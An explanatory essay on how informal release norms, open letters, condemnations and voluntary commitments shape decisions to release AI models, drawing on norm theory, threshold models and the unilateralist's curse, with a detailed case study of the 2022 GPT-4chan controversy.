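# How well community norms and public statements govern the release of AI models

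## What are release norms and public statements, and who uses them?

Releasing an AI model means making it, or parts of it such as its code, training data or weights, available to people outside the organisation that built it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Release norms are informal rules about what a developer should publish, what to test beforehand, whom to give access and when. Public statements are the letters, condemnations and promises people use to try to influence these decisions or to commit themselves to a course of action.

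Neither release norms nor public statements have the force of law, but they matter because the law leaves much about the release of AI models undecided. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that AI developers largely determined how their systems were released, and that no standards body existed to define a responsible release. A year earlier, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues had objected to each developer setting its own release policy. They argued that a single careless developer could cause widespread harm, and that each developer had to discover the same problems independently.

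### The forms of release

Liang and colleagues break a release decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. These choices differ most in whether the developer can later reverse them.

The most limited form of release is a paper without the model. As of 2022, Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues still count this as release, because a sufficiently detailed paper would let a well-funded reader reproduce the model. In practice, papers leave out too much for that, and the reader would also need code, data and a great deal of computing power. Publication can't be undone, but turning a published method into a working model is slow and expensive.

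Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and outsiders send it queries through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Hosted access is the form of release that a developer can most easily undo. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the developer can still update safety filters, monitor use, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. It can do all of this quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the developer Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals from two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated the same day, the company announced that it was disabling both models for every customer. Disabling a model does not remove the text and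 code that users have already generated with it.

Gated access limits a model to people who apply or accept stated conditions. It works reasonably well for hosted models, because the developer can close an account. Solaiman considered it unreliable for downloadable models, since an approved user can pass the files to someone else without the developer being able to tell. Gating these models still makes casual misuse harder.

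Staged release is a schedule that a developer can combine with any of the other forms of release. The developer gives access to more people, or publishes larger versions, in steps, with time in between to look for harm. The usual example is OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. A developer can stop between steps as long as the unreleased material has not leaked. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

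Open weights are trained parameters that anyone may download, run and alter. Zhang draws the line at the moment the weights become public, because the developer then loses every intervention available for a hosted model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional": the owner of a closed model can release its weights at any time, but nobody can take them back. Deleting the files from a website doesn't remove the copies elsewhere. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai acknowledged in August 2026 that it would have no control over how people modified or used its model GLM-5.3 after publication. It delayed the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first.

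People often call such models "open source", though most come without the training data and code that an outsider would need to reproduce them. Publishing a model also doesn't mean that everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a component is available, from access, meaning whether people have the hardware, skill and documentation to use it. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers to hold them. A free chat website can let far more people use a closed model. But an open release is permanent, and it lets people remove the safeguards and share the altered version.

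### Who decides

Sometimes one person decides whether to release a model. Connor Leahy, a self-described "curious hacker", independently replicated the largest version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding it back, and planned to publish the result. Lawfare reported that he then decided against it to help establish norms of responsible release.

More often a company decides, weighing safety against revenue and its competitors' plans. Zhang notes, for instance, that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over cybersecurity concerns. A site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which hosts models made by others, can refuse a model, restrict access to it or remove it, but only on its own site. Tse and colleagues still assign hosting platforms some of the work for models of intermediate risk, because the developer has so few controls left.

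Governments have also begun to decide how models are released, sometimes without a formal order. In June 2026 the Trump administration pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. OpenAI agreed but said this was not how it preferred to release models. It released the model widely in July after further government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the two sides as negotiating access case by case. Such requests fall between persuasion and law. This one carried more weight than a request from a group of professors would, because the administration had just switched off a competitor's models.

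### Four tools and how they differ from law

A community norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow because they believe others follow it and expect them to. One example is publishing a model card with a model. The card is a short document that describes the model's intended uses, its limits and how it performed in tests. Solaiman found that many companies included some documentation of this kind with their releases although no mechanism enforced it. Unlike a statute, which carries a penalty and stays in force when people ignore it, a norm depends only on those shared expectations and may disappear if enough members of the group stop complying.

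An open letter is a published statement in which named signatories ask someone to do or stop something. The best-known example is the March 2023 letter in which signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. The laboratories had no duty to comply or even to answer. Any influence such a letter has comes from who signs it and who reads it.

A condemnation is a public statement that a named person or organisation acted wrongly. In 2022 a group of AI researchers condemned the maker of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive message board. A court judging an act applies a rule that existed beforehand, hears the accused and can impose a penalty, but people who sign a condemnation don't have to do any of these things. They may be trying to establish the rule they accuse someone of breaking.

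A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that the law does not require it to make or keep. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. They promised to set up internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the document is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

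They were free to do that, but Anthropic had no such freedom in June. It thought the directive against its two models was mistaken and argued publicly that the process was not fair and transparent, but it complied. Unlike law, the four tools bind only those who accept them or who fear for their reputation, staff or customers if they refuse.

Norms and public statements can also become legally binding. The accord's text allows for its measures to become law or regulation later. A developer can also write a norm into a licence, as the makers of Stable Diffusion did with a Responsible AI License that forbids certain uses. The owner may then enforce the norm like any other contract term, but is unlikely to learn of a breach by someone who has downloaded the weights.

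Both individuals and organisations use these tools. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, deploy or govern AI, and sorted the challengers into affected individuals, public-interest groups, professional and employee collectives, and regulators. Regulators are included because they too sometimes lack the power to compel, for instance when a company has no assets in their jurisdiction. Individuals tended to act after a concrete injury, while employees and professional bodies often acted before any immediate harm, to defend standards in their trade. Most disputes over release are likewise about harm that has not yet happened.

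### What counts as success

People who disagree about whether a statement "worked" are often talking about different results. Four need separate treatment.

**The developer stops or reverses the release.** Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. The form of release limits what critics can achieve. A company can switch off a demonstration, but critics of an open-weight release are usually too late to get more than one copy removed.

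**A dispute can change later conduct**, either the criticised developer's or that of others who watched. Leahy's decision not to publish is an example. The change may appear long after the dispute, in a place where nobody thinks to look for it.

**A formal rule follows**, such as a statute or a host's written policy. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined roughly 1,060 AI incidents and found changes to a system's design or development after 112 of them and changes of law or policy after 79. These changes followed incidents with or without public criticism. The policy category is also broad, and includes TikTok adding a Dutch version of its privacy policy after users complained.

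A public statement can lead more people to regard a practice as wrong, or move a topic up the agenda. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed the pause letter, asked respondents whether they had expected the attention the letter received and whether they were satisfied with its public reception. A signatory could answer yes to both questions even if no laboratory had paused training.

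A statement can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. Pi and colleagues found that success in their cases was often partial or reversible, and they list "strategic concession" among the ways institutions deflect a challenge. A company may concede something visible to keep the practice its critics objected to most, and counting concessions alone would treat that as a success.

### The missing comparison

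The effect of a statement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. If a developer withdraws a model a week after an open letter, it might have done so that week anyway, in which case the letter had no effect.

Developers rarely explain their decisions, though it would help if they did. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, relied on news reports and public records. It suggests that organisations may have had other motives that those sources did not name, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections. The public record can be incomplete even when a government intervenes. Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, but Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)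 that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy them.

Decisions about AI systems also tend to have several causes at once. In the survey for *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), practitioners whose organisations had abandoned an AI system usually gave more than one kind of reason, most often organisational dynamics, development difficulties and lack of resources. Release decisions can have mixed motives too. Solaiman notes that developers withhold technical details and training code to protect intellectual property and competitive position as well as to prevent misuse. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company keeps its weights private out of respect for a norm or because it sells access to them. The reasons for Z.ai's two-week delay are similarly unclear. The company cited security, but Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways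 to regulate open models, which may also have made a cautious release seem prudent.

The evidence also depends on which cases researchers study. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact disputes in order to describe how such disputes unfold, so the share that succeeded is a poor guide to the next campaign's chances. They also left out manifestos and other statements that made no concrete demand of a specific target, a rule that would exclude many public statements about AI. The choice of source can even affect why systems appear to have been abandoned. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, abandoned systems drawn from a repository of AI incidents frequently involved discrimination, toxicity or other harm, while the surveyed practitioners often gave reasons unrelated to ethics. Because incident repositories exist to collect harms, anyone who relied on them alone would overestimate the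 role of ethical objections.

The distortion runs in both directions. The best-known campaigns tend to be those that achieved something dramatic, which makes public pressure look stronger than it is. But a developer who foresees criticism and quietly shelves a model leaves no incident to record, so some of the effect of public pressure goes unseen. Leahy's restraint is known because he had announced his plan beforehand.

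Some evidence helps show whether criticism caused a developer to change course. Criticism is a more likely cause if the developer reversed its decision within days and to its own disadvantage than if the change was gradual and profitable. It also helps to know what similar developers did when nobody was criticising them. Internal documents, when available, are better evidence than press releases. A company's stated reason is also some evidence, though it may cite ethics for a decision it had already made on legal or financial grounds.

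## How can words without legal force change a release decision?

A letter or a condemnation sometimes brings up a danger the developer hadn't considered. More often, its signatories hope to change what the developer expects other people to do. Much of the theory of norms is about such expectations.

### When people follow a norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri formally defines social norms in terms of these expectations. A rule of conduct for a type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies and prefer to follow it under certain conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. For some people, those two beliefs are enough. Others comply only if they also believe that those who expect compliance may reward it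 or punish violations, with punishments ranging from gossip to ostracism.

A rule can meet this definition even if nobody follows it. For example, AI researchers might all be willing to test their models for misuse before publishing them as long as their colleagues do the same, but none of them will test if each thinks the others don't.

Bicchieri illustrates the point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Someone who cares only about these payoffs defects whatever the other player does. Someone who accepts a norm of cooperation likes mutual cooperation best, but would rather both defect than cooperate alone. That person wants to match the other player, so their choice depends on what they expect the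 other player to do. For two AI developers, cooperating might mean spending three months on safety tests, and defecting might mean publishing immediately.

Release norms are easier to enforce when outsiders can see whether developers follow them. Bicchieri notes that a norm about private behaviour can keep its public support while many people break it. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a model's weights, but rarely how thoroughly it tested the model first.

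### What a signed letter adds

People are often wrong about what others think. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s, all of whom said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. In what social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, people share a view but act against it in public, each believing that no one else holds it. Researchers who privately object to a release could be in this position, each taking the others' silence as a sign that nobody else objects.

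A signed public letter can correct a person's mistake, as a private conversation can, but it can also create common knowledge, which means everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know their instructor will be late, but who may each think nobody else knows. When one of them says so aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but they all learn that the others know.

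Public statements matter when people will act only if others do too. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) considers people who would join a protest only if enough others came to make arrests unlikely. They need to hear about the protest, know that others have heard about it, and know that those others expect a crowd. An engineer considering an objection to an employer's release has a similar problem, since one objector is easier to dismiss than fifty.

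Some evidence suggests that publicity has an effect of its own. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, describes a study by the political scientist Eric Arias of an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. The programme changed villagers' attitudes to violence against women when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, but not significantly when they heard it at home on CD. Common knowledge is a plausible explanation, but people who listen together may also discuss the programme afterwards. The study also did not measure whether conduct changed.

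Chwe's other example, the end of footbinding in China, did involve conduct. Parents bound their daughters' feet because a girl with unbound feet would have struggled to marry. Members of anti-footbinding societies publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons removed much of the difficulty for daughters. The practice had lasted over 1,000 years and collapsed within a generation. But these families promised to change their own behaviour, while the signatories of most open letters about AI ask someone else to act. A reader learns that they disapprove of a release, but not what they will give up to prevent it. A letter in which engineers promised not to work for any company that skipped certain tests would be closer to the footbinding pledge.

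A condemnation shows that people disapprove of breaking the rule, but also that somebody has broken it. Under Bicchieri's two conditions, evidence that others break the rule may weaken the norm. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may decay very quickly once people find out how many others ignore them. Critics who say that the whole industry releases models recklessly may therefore weaken the norm they want to defend. It is probably safer to present a bad release as an exception, if it is one.

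### Why similar campaigns can end differently

Whether people sign a letter can depend on how many others have signed, as well as on whether they agree with it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of decision in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

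Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others have started. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot would end with one rioter.

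Let r be the share of the crowd that has already joined, and F(r) the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. At the next step, the share that has joined is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) equals r. In the second crowd this happens at 1%, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Signing a letter is also easier when others sign too, particularly for someone whose employer or funder may dislike it. A campaign can therefore stall after a few names even though nearly everyone would have signed a letter that already had fifty. Organisers can reduce this danger by collecting the early signatures privately and publishing them together, or by letting people sign on condition that others do. Chwe describes a similar system for reporting sexual assault, Callisto, which forwards a survivor's evidence to the authorities only if another person uploads evidence about the same perpetrator,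 so nobody has to be the sole accuser.

Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. He compared two crowds that were identical except for one person's willingness to join a riot. Everyone in the first crowd rioted, but only one person in the second did, so a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Similarly, a letter that attracts few signatures is weak evidence that researchers approve of a release.

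Later work suggests that Granovetter's example exaggerates how fragile such cascades are. In his example, people always act when their threshold is reached and never before. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who occasionally acted too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone would eventually act early and keep the cascade going. Chance could even start a cascade in a group with too few instigators. These effects grew with group size, so a letter addressed to thirty specialists probably depends more on its first few signatories than one open to thousands. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tested its model on real petitions.

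### How disapproval becomes a cost

A developer that doesn't share its critics' view may still hold a model back if releasing it would be too expensive. Let B be the benefit of releasing the model compared with holding it back, and C the costs the developer expects regardless of any criticism. Each possible reaction to the criticism, such as a customer leaving, has a probability q and would cost the developer an amount L. The developer releases the model if

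B > C + the sum of q × L over all the possible reactions.

Suppose a release is worth $10 million to a developer and has an expected cost of $6 million. A public letter then raises the chance of losing a $20 million customer from 5% to 15%, which adds $2 million to the expected cost. The developer still releases the model. A developer with the same costs but only $7 million to gain would have released the model before the letter, but would now hold back. So a letter can add to a developer's costs without changing its decision, and it is most likely to change the decisions of developers who were close to undecided. Criticism may even increase the benefit of releasing, if it brings the developer attention or provokes a backlash in its favour.

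*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses several ways a careless release can harm the developer. One is loss of reputation, which matters most to a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. It matters much less to a developer who is anonymous or plans only one release.

Employees can also put pressure on a company. Askell and colleagues point out that staff at technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build. If skilled researchers leave or refuse to join, the company's next model may be worse. A letter from respected researchers therefore has some force even if the public never hears of it, because the signatories are the people the company wants to hire.

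Hosts can keep a developer from reaching its audience, but they may act too late. According to the forum post *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, users had downloaded and copied GPT-4chan before Hugging Face disabled downloads.

Customers may refuse to buy a product they consider unsafe, or pay less for it, and investors may then worry about revenue and lawsuits. But Askell and colleagues expect most buyers of AI systems to know little about how safe the systems are. Buyers can learn some of this from public criticism. Criticism has less effect when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, such as targets of fraud, because they have no purchases to withhold.

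Finally, a developer may fear that a scandal will lead to regulation. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt the government. But a new law would burden every developer, while only one would profit from a careless release. A company that considers only its own share of the burden will therefore do too little to prevent such a law.

All of these pressures have more influence when the developer can still change its mind. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it at any time, so criticism after the launch can still lead it to do so. Once weights are public, the developer gains little by withdrawing them, and later criticism can mainly affect the next release.

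The calculation assumes that developers care only about their own gains and losses. Askell and colleagues assume something similar as a worst case, but they don't believe it, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. People inside a company may hold a model back because a critic has convinced them that it is dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nearly every developer holds a dangerous model back, a single release of open weights can make it available to everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. In their model, every member wants what is best for all, but each can misjudge the step's value. If the step is harmful, only someone who badly overestimates its value will take it, and a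 larger group is more likely to contain such a person. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that each of n developers independently has a probability p of wrongly releasing a harmful model. The probability that one of them refrains is 1 − p, and the probability that they all refrain is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one wrongful release is therefore

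1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 20 developers has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 64%. If a norm reduces each developer's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. But if the number of capable developers grows to 100, it rises to 63%, even though each developer is as careful as before. To keep it at 18%, each of the 100 would have to reduce its chance of error to about 0.2%.

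Developers won't all respect a norm equally. Suppose 95 out of 100 obey it, and the other five ignore it and each have an independent 20% chance of releasing the model. The chance of at least one release is then 67%. The norm would probably fail to keep the weights private, even though 95% compliance is a great success by most standards.

The same level of compliance achieves more when developers host their models. The five careless companies can still restrict or shut down their models when problems appear, and critics and customers can press them to do so. Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse is milder when an action can be undone. Some of it remains, because undoing a mistake takes resources and the harm may come before anyone notices. Someone intent on misuse also needs only one careless service and can use it until the company steps in.

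The formula holds only if developers make their mistakes independently, but in practice they read many of the same papers and run many of the same tests. Shared mistakes reduce the chance of at least one wrongful release. If all 20 developers always reached the same decision, the chance would be 5% instead of 64%, but when one erred, all would. After one developer publishes a model, the others may also see little point in holding back, which leads to more releases but doesn't affect the chance of the first. Nobody knows the true value of p, so these percentages only illustrate how the risk grows with the number of developers.

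A rule that lets anyone block a release creates the opposite problem because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, the most pessimistic person then decides. If 20 reviewers each had a veto, and each independently objected to 5% of the releases that would do more good than harm, together they would block 64% of those releases.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when any one member of a group could act without the others' agreement, each should become less willing to act alone. They might pool their information, demand stronger evidence before acting, or accept a majority vote. If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is less than one in a billion. It would be much higher if they shared the same mistakes.

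Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, without holding an actual vote, people could choose to act only if they think most of those able to take the same step would favour it. An open letter gives a developer some evidence of whether they would, which is a reason to take it seriously even if it carries no threat. The evidence is biased, though, because people who support a release don't sign letters against it. Many signatories may also be unable to build such a model themselves. Whether that should disqualify them is debatable, because Bostrom and colleagues note that there may be moral grounds for giving a vote to everyone an action would affect.

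Scientists have sometimes agreed to restrict their work without a law requiring it. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help someone make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. Bostrom and colleagues say only that this may have helped. Scientists usually need a journal to get credit for a discovery, but an AI developer can put a model online without one.

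There is also a case for acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have made the world better off if people had always followed it. But they argue that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that scientists, who now win prizes for originality, need less encouragement to act alone than they once did. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses their admission against them. For AI releases, the argument for conformity is strongest where a mistake would be serious and permanent. It gives little reason to discourage an unpopular release that the developer could easily reverse.

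### Competition between developers

In the unilateralist's curse, everyone means well, but developers also compete. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that competition can lead companies to spend less on safety than they would prefer. If one company cuts its testing to release sooner, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier products.

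Bicchieri's payoffs show how public criticism could help. Let t be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival doing the safety tests. Testing gives the developer 3t on average. Skipping the tests gives it 4t + (1 − t), or 3t + 1, which is better by 1 however much it trusts its rival. Now suppose that a developer loses 2 through public criticism if it skips the tests while its rival does them, but loses nothing if both skip, because neither stands out. Skipping now gives 2t + (1 − t), or t + 1, so testing is the better choice whenever t is above one half. Because the choice now depends on how much the developer trusts its rival, a joint public commitment could help by raising t, if the companies believe each other.

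Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that others will cooperate
- a larger benefit when everyone cooperates
- a smaller loss for a company that is careful when others aren't
- a smaller gain for a company that is careless when others are careful
- a worse result when everyone is careless

Close races make cooperation harder, because a company gains more by cutting corners when its rival is just behind. Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that breaks an understanding can expect retaliation later. Companies can only retaliate if they can see what their rivals are doing, so Askell and colleagues recommend that developers explain their release decisions and let outsiders examine some of their work. They also acknowledge that companies may cooperate only partly, and that it may be unclear whether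 a company has kept its side of an agreement. Specific promises, such as withholding weights until a named test is complete, leave less room for dispute than a promise to be responsible.

The argument holds only if coming first is a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If coming first is worth little, companies have less reason to neglect safety.

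Experience in other industries gives some indication of whether voluntary cooperation lasts. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect plants and share good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties.

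## What did the condemnation of GPT-4chan achieve?

In June 2022, AI researchers tried several of these tools on a single release, GPT-4chan. A few individuals criticised the model, its host then restricted it, and two weeks later researchers began signing a public condemnation. This order of events is well documented and rules out some explanations of what happened.

### The bots and the release

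Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher known for YouTube videos about AI papers, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning, or further training, GPT-J, a model whose weights the research group EleutherAI had published for anyone to use. He trained it on text from a public dataset of about 134.5 million posts, written over three and a half years on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many of the board's users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages, and the model learned to imitate them.

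Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ through bots, without telling its users. According to Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, he later added nine more bots to the first, and these wrote 15,000 posts in 24 hours. Altogether the bots wrote over 30,000 posts, about a tenth of all posts on the board while they were running. Some users suspected a government agent or a whole team of people. Empty posts gave the bots away. The model had learned to submit them from people who posted a picture without text. Users went on accusing each other of being bots even after Kilcher had stopped his.

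On 3 June Kilcher revealed the experiment in a video in which he called GPT-4chan the worst AI ever. He published the weights on Hugging Face the same day, along with a demo and the code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. In the model card he warned that the model would very likely produce hate speech and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

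A Hugging Face employee wrote in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion on the model's page, that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release and that it should have asked him to wait.

### How Hugging Face changed its mind

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, alerted a Hugging Face researcher within hours of the video's release. On 6 June she argued on Twitter that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment, because Kilcher had exposed people to discriminatory comments without their knowledge or consent. She added that many of those people were probably underage.

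According to *Decision to Post*, she also joined a thread on the model's page. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, had opened it under the username KCramer. Cramer could understand training the model but not letting it post 30,000 messages unfiltered. She had tried the demo four times on harmless text. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

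Oakden-Rayner agreed that there was nothing wrong with making and testing such a model. Her main concern was that anyone could download it. She proposed copying medicine, where researchers who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their study and sign an agreement. For one well-known medical dataset, they must also pass a course in research ethics.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, replied that the 4chan experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that after much internal debate the company had decided to keep the model. It required clear warnings about the model's problems and allowed no demo on the page. Delangue thought researchers could learn from comparing GPT-4chan with other models. He added that Hugging Face was already working on a way to gate such models and was now giving it priority. Other users asked why the model should stay open until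 the gate was ready if it was dangerous enough to need one.

On 7 June Delangue announced that staff in Paris had rushed out a first version of the gate that morning. *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* reported the same day that Hugging Face had gone further and blocked all downloads, so the gate had little time to have any effect.

Kilcher offered to accept warnings, registration or any other condition Hugging Face wanted. An employee explained that the company had first hoped to agree changes with him but had run out of time, and that its concern about harmful content then outweighed the value of open research. The company later made the block indefinite because it could find no licence or access restriction that would ensure people used the model only for research. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported on 21 June that the company had made this decision the day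 before.

The early criticism very probably caused the removal. Hugging Face had already considered whether to remove the model and decided to keep it, then reversed that decision within about a day of the main complaints. According to the employee, the company also looked into the model further as people spoke out about it. Journalists were asking questions by then too, and nobody can fully separate their influence from that of the critics they were quoting.

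The critics had less influence on the gating feature, which Hugging Face was already building when they complained. They probably led Hugging Face to release the feature days or weeks sooner and to use it first on GPT-4chan.

Hugging Face's block also did little to make the model unavailable, since it ended only casual access and anyone prepared to look could still find a copy. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford PhD student, wrote in *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy* (The Gradient, 2022) that the model was downloaded over 1,400 times before the block. More than a thousand of those downloads had happened by 6 June, so Kilcher's video probably attracted more of them than the criticism did. Several people posted copies elsewhere, and text-generation-webui, a program for running language models on one's own computer, continued to support the model, as its *GPT-4chan* help page shows.

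### The statement of 21 June

Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich published "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan" on 21 June. A month earlier, Liang had co-written the call for community norms, which proposed a review board for releases. The condemnation had more than 200 signatures when Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* covered it, and 360 by 5 July. The signatories included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, staff of DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and two of the researchers who compiled the /pol/ dataset Kilcher used.

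Kilcher had switched off the bots before he published the video, and Hugging Face had blocked downloads two weeks before the statement appeared, so the statement cannot have caused either. Some of the people who signed it may have helped to bring about the block as individuals, by speaking up in the first few days, when Hugging Face was still deciding. Roman Ring, for example, a research engineer at DeepMind, argued with Kilcher on Twitter on 6 June.

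Liang and Reich wrote that Kilcher's actions deserved censure and invited others to agree. They did not ask for a removal, an apology or anything else, and a statement like this can succeed only by changing what people think or what they do next time.

The rule the signatories had in mind separates training a model from deploying it. They accepted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as building a tool that detects hate speech or studying how people talk on a forum. But they condemned using the model to post tens of thousands of hateful messages under the pretence that people had written them. Under this rule, a laboratory could train the same model, measure what it writes and publish the results, as long as it didn't test the model on people who don't know they are talking to one.

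Researchers were already largely following that rule. Kurenkov listed four papers on hate-speech detection in which researchers had trained or used models to generate hateful text, and none of these researchers had released a model trained for that purpose.

The statement is much less clear about Kilcher's release of the model on 3 June. Liang and Reich mentioned it only in passing and did not say whether he should have published the weights. That question was central to Oakden-Rayner's criticism, and Hugging Face had to answer it. Developers can learn from the statement that they should not deceive people with bots, but not whether they should release a toxic model for download.

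Some readers also missed the distinction. *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*, in AI Business, reported that researchers were condemning the model's creation, which Liang and Reich had been careful not to condemn. *Automated Trolling* (Vee 2022), an essay on the case by a writing scholar at the University of Pittsburgh, described the statement as censuring the model's release. A norm can't guide people who disagree about what it forbids, and even sympathetic readers came away with three versions of this one.

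### Was anyone harmed?

Kilcher's main defence was that nobody could point to any harm. He asked Oakden-Rayner for a concrete example of harm that was caused by the model's availability and would not have been possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words. When Motherboard asked about the bots, he said that he was a YouTuber and not an academic, that the whole thing was a prank, and that the bots' posts were milder than most posts on /pol/.

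Among Kilcher's critics, Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, replied that the harm was foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it to happen. The AI researcher Anna Rogers compared the effect of such posts on mental health to passive smoking, whose harm accumulates. Ring thought the bots might have pushed somebody "over the edge in their worldview". Kurenkov argued that Kilcher had saved a would-be harasser several steps, since someone who could program but knew little about AI would have struggled to train the model.

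Kilcher had a fair point about the weights, since GPT-J and the /pol/ dataset were both public and a capable person could have made a similar model. But Kurenkov reports that the project took about three months, and a ready-made model spares others most of that work. Kilcher also said that the model was hard to aim at a particular target and that most websites have defences against automatic posting. If he was right, the release added only a little to the danger. Kurenkov claimed only that Kilcher's actions were harmful "to some extent".

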